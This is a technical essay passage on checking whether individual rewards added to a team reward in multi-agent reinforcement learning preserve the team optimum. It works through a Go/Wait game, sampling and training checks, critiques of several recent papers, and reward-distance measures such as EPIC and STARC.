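A reward that fails the check may still be harmless in the designer's own task, because failing only means that it isn't guaranteed to be harmless in every task. Jenner and colleagues prove that, for a single agent that can control where it goes, knowing which moves are possible doesn't widen the set of guaranteed bonuses. A bonus without the guarantee may even improve the equilibria. In an example by Garrido-Merchán, each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma also receives the other player's reward, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium.

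### Size: how much could the individual reward cost the team?

Suppose that λr_i is at most k in magnitude at every step. Its discounted total for an episode then lies between −k/(1 − γ) and k/(1 − γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A unilateral change can therefore raise this total by at most 2k/(1 − γ).

Let L again be the team's loss from the change and G the agent's gain in individual reward. The shaped reward favours the change only if λG is greater than L, so

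L < λG ≤ 2k/(1 − γ)

With k = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, a change that the shaped reward favours can lower the team's return by at most 0.02/0.01 = 2. This bound is small if success is worth 100, but too loose to be useful if success is worth 1.

The designer can often tighten the limit. In an episode of N steps, the discounts sum to (1 − γ^N)/(1 − γ), so for 25 steps the limit falls from 2 to about 0.44. If λr_i always lies between a and b, b − a can replace 2k. The limit for a bonus between 0 and k is therefore half the limit for one between −k and k.

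In the Go/Wait game, λr_i lies between −3λ and 2λ, and there is only one step, so a change that an agent favours can lower the team reward by at most 5λ. Leaving the team optimum lowers it by 10, so the size check shows that the optimum is an equilibrium for any weight up to 2. The largest safe weight is actually 3.33. The check is stricter than necessary because it includes the case where an agent swaps the collision penalty for the bonus of 2, but an agent that leaves the optimum can only swap the penalty for 0.

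In longer tasks, the size check rarely proves that the team optimum is an exact equilibrium, because some changes, such as delaying by one step, barely reduce the team's return. It still shows that no agent can gain more than 2k/(1 − γ) by deviating from the optimum. This limit covers only one agent's change at a time. In the public goods game, each player who holds back one unit reduces the group's total payoff by c − 1, so a hundred players doing this reduce it by a hundred times as much.

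*Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies the same situation, in which each player receives a common reward plus an individual term no larger than κ. The paper measures how far a game is from a potential game by comparing each player's gain from a unilateral policy change with the change in a function of the joint policy. The largest difference between the two is that function's error, and α is the smallest error any suitable function can achieve. A joint policy that maximises the best function is an equilibrium to within α, meaning that no player can gain more than α by changing only their own policy.

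Guo and colleagues prove that α is at most 2κ/(1 − γ)². With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 200, a hundred times the limit derived above. That simpler argument gives a smaller limit because it uses the team return itself as the function, so the difference is just the change in the individual total. In Guo and colleagues' numerical estimates for a three-player game, α also grew much more slowly with the discount factor than their bound does.

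A measure published in February 2026 applies similar reasoning to language models. Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, compare one model that writes a whole answer with several models that each write a part. The full answer has a true reward R, which they replace with R̄, the average of separate rewards for the parts. They define the worst-case gap as

α = the largest value of |R̄ − R| over all prompts and answers

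This α is different from the one in Guo and colleagues' work. A team that maximises R̄ can lose up to 2α in true reward, because R̄ can be up to α too high for the answer the team chooses and up to α too low for the best one. Su and Wu's guarantee therefore applies only if the designer accepts an error ε greater than 2α. The number of training samples it requires grows roughly as 1/(ε − 2α)². When ε = 0.1, a gap of α = 0.03 requires about six times as many samples as no gap, and at α = 0.05 the guarantee no longer applies.

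The gap is easy to understand but has several weaknesses as a test of agreement. Adding 0.5 to every value of R̄ changes no incentives but can raise α by 0.5. The largest gap in a sample may also be far below the true maximum. And because all the models in this analysis maximise the same R̄, the gap applies to pooled rewards and can't detect an agent that gains at its teammates' expense. In the Go/Wait game with pooled rewards, the gap is 6λ, which guarantees the right optimum for weights below 10/12, or about 0.83, although the exact limit is 1.25.

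Su and Wu also tested the idea on artificial prediction tasks. Separate learners did about as well as a single learner when the parts depended only weakly on each other, and worse when the dependence was strong. This fits the theory, but Su and Wu varied the strength of the dependence and did not measure α itself.

### Sampled changes: do the two rewards move in opposite directions?

The size check assumes the worst case for r_i. With a simulator, a designer can instead measure how changing one agent's policy affects r_i and T.

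The designer starts with a joint policy, such as a saved copy from an earlier training run, and replaces one agent's policy, perhaps with an older copy or one that takes a different action in certain states. Running both versions of the joint policy many times gives an estimate of how much the team return and that agent's individual return change. After repeating this for many agents and policies, the designer can count how often the two returns change in opposite directions. This frequency is closely related to the degree of factoredness.

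In the Go/Wait game, if the teammate chooses Go, an agent that switches from Go to Wait lowers T by 10 and gains 3 in individual reward. If the teammate chooses Wait, an agent that switches from Wait to Go gains 2 in individual reward and leaves T at 0. So for half of the possible switches, the changes in individual reward and T have opposite signs, and for the other half, T doesn't change.

The count is the same at every weight, even though this reward is harmless at λ = 1 and rules out the team optimum at λ = 5. A designer should therefore also record the sizes of the changes. If a change away from a good joint policy lowers T by L and raises r_i by G, then L/G is an upper limit on the weight at which the agents will stay with that policy. Here L/G is 10/3, which equals the largest safe weight.

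In larger tasks, a random sample of changes can miss the ones on which the two rewards disagree. If they disagree on 1% of changes, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of those changes, and a sample of 300 has a 5% chance. A learning agent doesn't choose its changes at random, so it may find one that the sample missed.

Noise can also give a measured change the wrong sign. If the team return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 1, detecting a difference of 0.1 at two standard errors takes about 800 episodes with each policy. Using the same starting states and random seeds for both policies can reduce this number. If the environment and the teammates are deterministic, the designer can compare single episodes instead of averages. Any two episodes that the rewards rank in opposite orders are then a warning, because Abboud and Gal's guarantee no longer applies.

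### A known good policy: will an agent learn to leave it?

Training an agent to deviate from a joint policy that does the task well is a better way to find the important changes than guessing them. That policy could come from a hand-written script, an easier version of the task or an earlier successful run.

The designer first scores a team-optimal joint policy under the team reward and under each agent's shaped reward. Then one agent continues training on its shaped reward while the others keep their policies fixed. If it finds a policy with a clearly higher shaped return, the joint policy isn't an equilibrium under the shaped rewards. The designer repeats this for every agent. If an agent switches to a different policy without lowering the team return, it may have moved to another team optimum, which usually does no harm.

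If an agent stays, the evidence is weaker, because the learning algorithm might have missed a better policy. Repeating the training with different random seeds and starting some runs from an untrained policy helps strengthen the evidence.

This check can also estimate the largest safe weight. Each time an agent's departure lowers the team reward, the designer calculates L/G, sets the weight just below that ratio and trains again. The process stops when no agent leaves. In the Go/Wait game at λ = 5, one round is enough because the first departure gives the largest safe weight.

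Longer tasks may need more than one round. In the earlier example, the agent collects 0.1 for each step it delays its walk to the goal. With episodes of 100 steps and a weight of 5, it learns never to go to the goal. The team loses 8.18 and the agent gains 6.34 in individual reward, so the ratio is 1.29. At a weight just below 1.29, the agent goes to the goal as late as possible, and the ratio is 0.818. At a weight just below 0.818, it leaves the start at once. A designer who stopped after the first round would have set the weight more than 50% too high.

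A good joint policy also helps to explain a failed training run. If the team never learns the task, but no agent can gain by leaving the good policy, the incentives probably allow success and the learners failed to find it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that training on a reward and looking at the result can't show whether the reward or the learning was at fault.

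### A small version: what does the exact solution look like?

In a small enough version of the task, the designer can replace the training runs with exact calculations. Two agents on a 3 × 3 grid have 81 possible pairs of positions and, with five actions each, 25 joint actions. If both agents can see the whole grid, a standard planning algorithm can find the team optimum by treating them as one agent that chooses both actions.

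A designer can check whether the team optimum is an equilibrium under the shaped rewards by fixing one agent's policy at its part of the optimum and finding the other agent's best response, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. If neither agent can earn more by deviating, the optimum is an equilibrium. Repeating the calculation at different weights gives the largest safe weight. For very small games, the designer can also list every equilibrium to see whether the added reward has removed bad ones, as the Go/Wait reward does at weights between 0 and 10/3.

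The Go/Wait game could be a small version of a task in which two robots have to meet. It includes the collision penalty but not travel time, so a check on it would miss any reward for delay. A small version should therefore keep the full task's discount factor, its rules for ending an episode and any reward that agents can collect repeatedly.

A simplified version of the task should also keep the physical cause of a possible conflict. For example, a grid version of the Attack task would hide the conflict between reaching the landmark and avoiding collisions if several agents could share a square without penalty. The number of agents can matter too. In the public goods game, the largest safe weight falls as the group grows.

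If the agents have only partial observations, even a small version of the problem can be hard to solve exactly. A designer can first let the agents see everything, but the result applies only to agents with full observations.

### Training runs: what happens to the team return?

Even after the other checks, a designer should plot the team return separately from the individual returns, because the shaped return can improve while the team does worse. In the Go/Wait game at λ = 5, the two shaped rewards add up to −10 when both agents Go, which is the team optimum, and to 10 when only one does. If the agents moved from the first outcome to the second, the total shaped reward would rise by 20 while the team reward fell from 10 to 0.

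If individual reward rises while team return falls, as in some of the experiments published with IRAT, that suggests the two rewards conflict. It isn't proof, because the learning algorithm may have become unstable for another reason.

A comparison run with the added reward's weight set to zero shows what that reward contributes. If the agents learn nothing without it, the team reward was probably too rare to learn from. If they do better without it, as in the football experiment, the added reward is probably harmful. Both settings need the same amount of training and several random seeds, because a difference between two single runs could be luck.

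The designer can also remove the added reward at the end of training and let the agents continue on T alone. If the team return then rises, the added reward was probably holding it back. In the Go/Wait game, a pair with one agent Going and the other Waiting would recover, because the waiting agent now earns 10 by Going. If both agents are Waiting, neither would gain by switching alone, so a flat team return after the removal doesn't show that the agents have reached the optimum.

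Good results in training don't show that a reward will work under other conditions. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on that reward correctly goes to A. But if A later becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

### A score that the stated reward can't produce

The results must also make clear which reward the score measures. Akella's 2025 paper *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* shows how confusing results can be when this is unclear. In its experiment, three agents had to cover three landmarks in 25-step episodes. Akella trained them with MAPPO, which has a central critic; IPPO, its independent counterpart; and DMARL-RSA, a new method in which each agent also learns its own reward function.

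The stated environment reward is minus the agents' distances to their nearest landmarks, minus any collision penalties. It can't be greater than zero. Yet MAPPO's score is positive:

| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **MAPPO** | 1.92 | 0.273 |
| **DMARL-RSA** | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| **IPPO** | −23.19 | 0.960 |

Akella calls the contrast between the two columns a coordination paradox and suggests that the MAPPO agents found positions that reduced their total distance to the landmarks. But reducing that distance can't produce a positive score. And if the agents had stayed very close to landmarks, they should have covered at least one most of the time.

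A more likely explanation is that the score included training bonuses. During training, the agents received 0.5 for each covered landmark, plus a bonus of unstated size for approaching one. The paper doesn't specify whether the reported scores include these bonuses. But Akella mentions that MAPPO's returns at the start of training ranged from about −20 to +19 across random seeds, and no policy could earn +19 from the stated reward alone.

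Counting the bonuses doesn't fully explain the gap, however. According to the text, all three methods received the same hand-written bonuses. If the coverage figures are averages per step, the coverage bonus would give MAPPO about 3.4 per episode and IPPO 12, so it would favour IPPO. The approach bonus could make up the difference, or the methods' scores might measure different rewards. The paper's list of settings also seems to contradict the text, because it includes only the learned reward and the environment reward for DMARL-RSA, not the hand-written bonuses.

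The gap of 26.12 between MAPPO and DMARL-RSA is therefore weak evidence that agents need central training to coordinate. MAPPO did worst on landmark coverage, the paper's other measure. Akella also writes that the learned rewards improved coverage by 7.5% over IPPO, but in the reported figures coverage fell by that much. Scoring every method on the environment reward alone and comparing each score with the highest possible value would have exposed the problem before publication.

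### A language-model search that scores the team reward

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) reports results that are easier to check. Urgun and Gungor used a language model to write a program that computes individual rewards for Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook and deliver soup. The team earns 20 for each delivery and nothing for the steps before it. Each agent trains on this team reward plus λ times its individual reward.

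The search had two generations, with four candidate programs in each. An automatic check rejected programs that crashed, gave random outputs or produced rewards outside a fixed range. The researchers then trained new agents on each valid program for 21 rounds and ranked the programs by team reward alone. The language model received the scores and several measurements of the agents' behaviour before it wrote the second generation.

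The table gives the average team reward per episode in four kitchen layouts, for agents trained on the team reward alone and for the selected program from each generation.

| Layout | Team reward only | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 231 | 322 | 381 |

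Since each delivery is worth 20, the average reward should be 20 times the average number of deliveries. This holds for 11 of the 12 results. The exception is Coordination Ring with the team reward only, where the reported 0.15 deliveries would give a reward of 3, but the reported reward is 13. The 0.15 is probably a misprint for 0.65, which would also fit the "nearly 12-fold increase" in deliveries that Urgun and Gungor describe.

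The large gains in Forced Coordination and Coordination Ring are good evidence that the added rewards helped agents learn within a short training budget. But the comparison favours the search, which could pick the best of several training runs. The reported variation is between evaluation episodes, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The researchers also didn't test a search without the behavioural measurements, so it is unclear whether those measurements helped.

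Selecting programs by team reward removes those that led to poor results in training, but it doesn't establish that the team optimum is still an equilibrium. A program that stops the optimum from being an equilibrium could still be selected if its agents deliver more soup after 21 rounds than agents trained with the other programs.

Two of the measurements sound as though they would detect this problem. For two agents with total individual rewards S_1 and S_2, the payoff imbalance is

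|S_1 − S_2| / (|S_1| + |S_2|)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It is 0 when the agents receive equal amounts and 1 when one agent receives everything. Incentive alignment is the correlation between the two agents' individual rewards from step to step, so it is 1 when they always rise and fall together.

Both measurements compare the agents' rewards with each other and leave out T, yet two agents can receive identical rewards for ruining the task. Suppose each agent in the Go/Wait game received −3 if both Go and 0 otherwise. Their rewards would always be equal, so the imbalance would be 0 and the alignment across the four outcomes would be 1. But at any weight above 10/3, this reward rules out the team optimum.

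A reward that agrees perfectly with T can also score badly. When two robots inspect site X and a third inspects site Y, their difference rewards are 0, 0 and 3. The three-agent version of the imbalance formula gives these rewards a 1, the worst possible value, even though difference rewards in this game always rank an agent's choices the same way T does.

Urgun and Gungor describe the measurements as summaries of behaviour and don't claim that the measurements identify equilibria. The measurements may still help a designer notice that one agent receives almost no feedback. In Forced Coordination, where each agent depends on the other to pass ingredients, the imbalance fell as the team reward improved. To test agreement with the task, a designer would have to compare each agent's individual gains with the team's gains, as in the check with sampled changes.

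### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who learn rewards from human feedback similarly need to know how far a learned reward is from the true one. Subtracting one reward from the other isn't enough, because doubling a reward changes its values without changing any agent's preferences, and adding a potential difference can do the same.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which works in two steps. The first converts each reward to a standard form, so that rewards that differ only by a potential become identical. The second calculates the correlation ρ between the standard forms over a chosen set of moves. The distance is

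√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, provided that the chosen moves cover those the optimal policies make.

The limit includes a factor K that measures how well the moves are covered. If every move has equal weight, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions. For 100 states and five actions, that is 50,000. Five agents with five actions each have 3,125 joint actions, so K can reach about 31 million for the same 100 states.

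EPIC doesn't use the rules of the environment, so it may compare rewards on moves that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be very inaccurate on such moves, because its training data contained nothing like them. It proposes a distance, DARD, that uses information about which moves are possible.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) also takes the environment into account. A STARC distance removes differences due to potential-based shaping and any variation that averages out over the possible next states, scales the rewards to a standard size, and then measures how far apart they are. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward, and that EPIC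 gives neither under their definition of that loss. In their experiments, STARC distances tracked the worst-case loss more closely than EPIC and DARD did.

All three distances are defined for a single decision-maker. A designer could treat the team as one agent that chooses the joint action, but the distance can then overstate or understate the disagreement. In the Go/Wait game at λ = 3, the EPIC distance between T and agent 1's shaped reward is 0.77 if all four outcomes have equal weight. This is larger than the distance between two unrelated rewards, yet the only equilibrium is for both agents to Go. Conversely, if the agents' individual rewards cancel when summed, the distance between the summed shaped reward and T is zero, although one agent may have a strong reason to leave the team optimum.

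The closest multi-agent counterpart is the measure by Guo and colleagues, because it compares what an agent gains by changing its policy alone. It is hard to compute because it covers every state and every possible policy change. Their estimation method solves an optimisation problem with infinitely many constraints.

A designer can also adapt the single-agent distances by fixing the teammates' policies. If the remaining agent can see the full state, it faces an ordinary single-agent task. A STARC distance of zero between T and the agent's shaped reward then means that both rewards rank all the agent's policies in the same order. In the Go/Wait game with a teammate that always Goes, the distance is zero at every weight below 10/3 and at its maximum at every weight above it. In a larger task, the designer would have to repeat the calculation for each agent and each set of teammates' policies,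 starting with those in the good joint policy.
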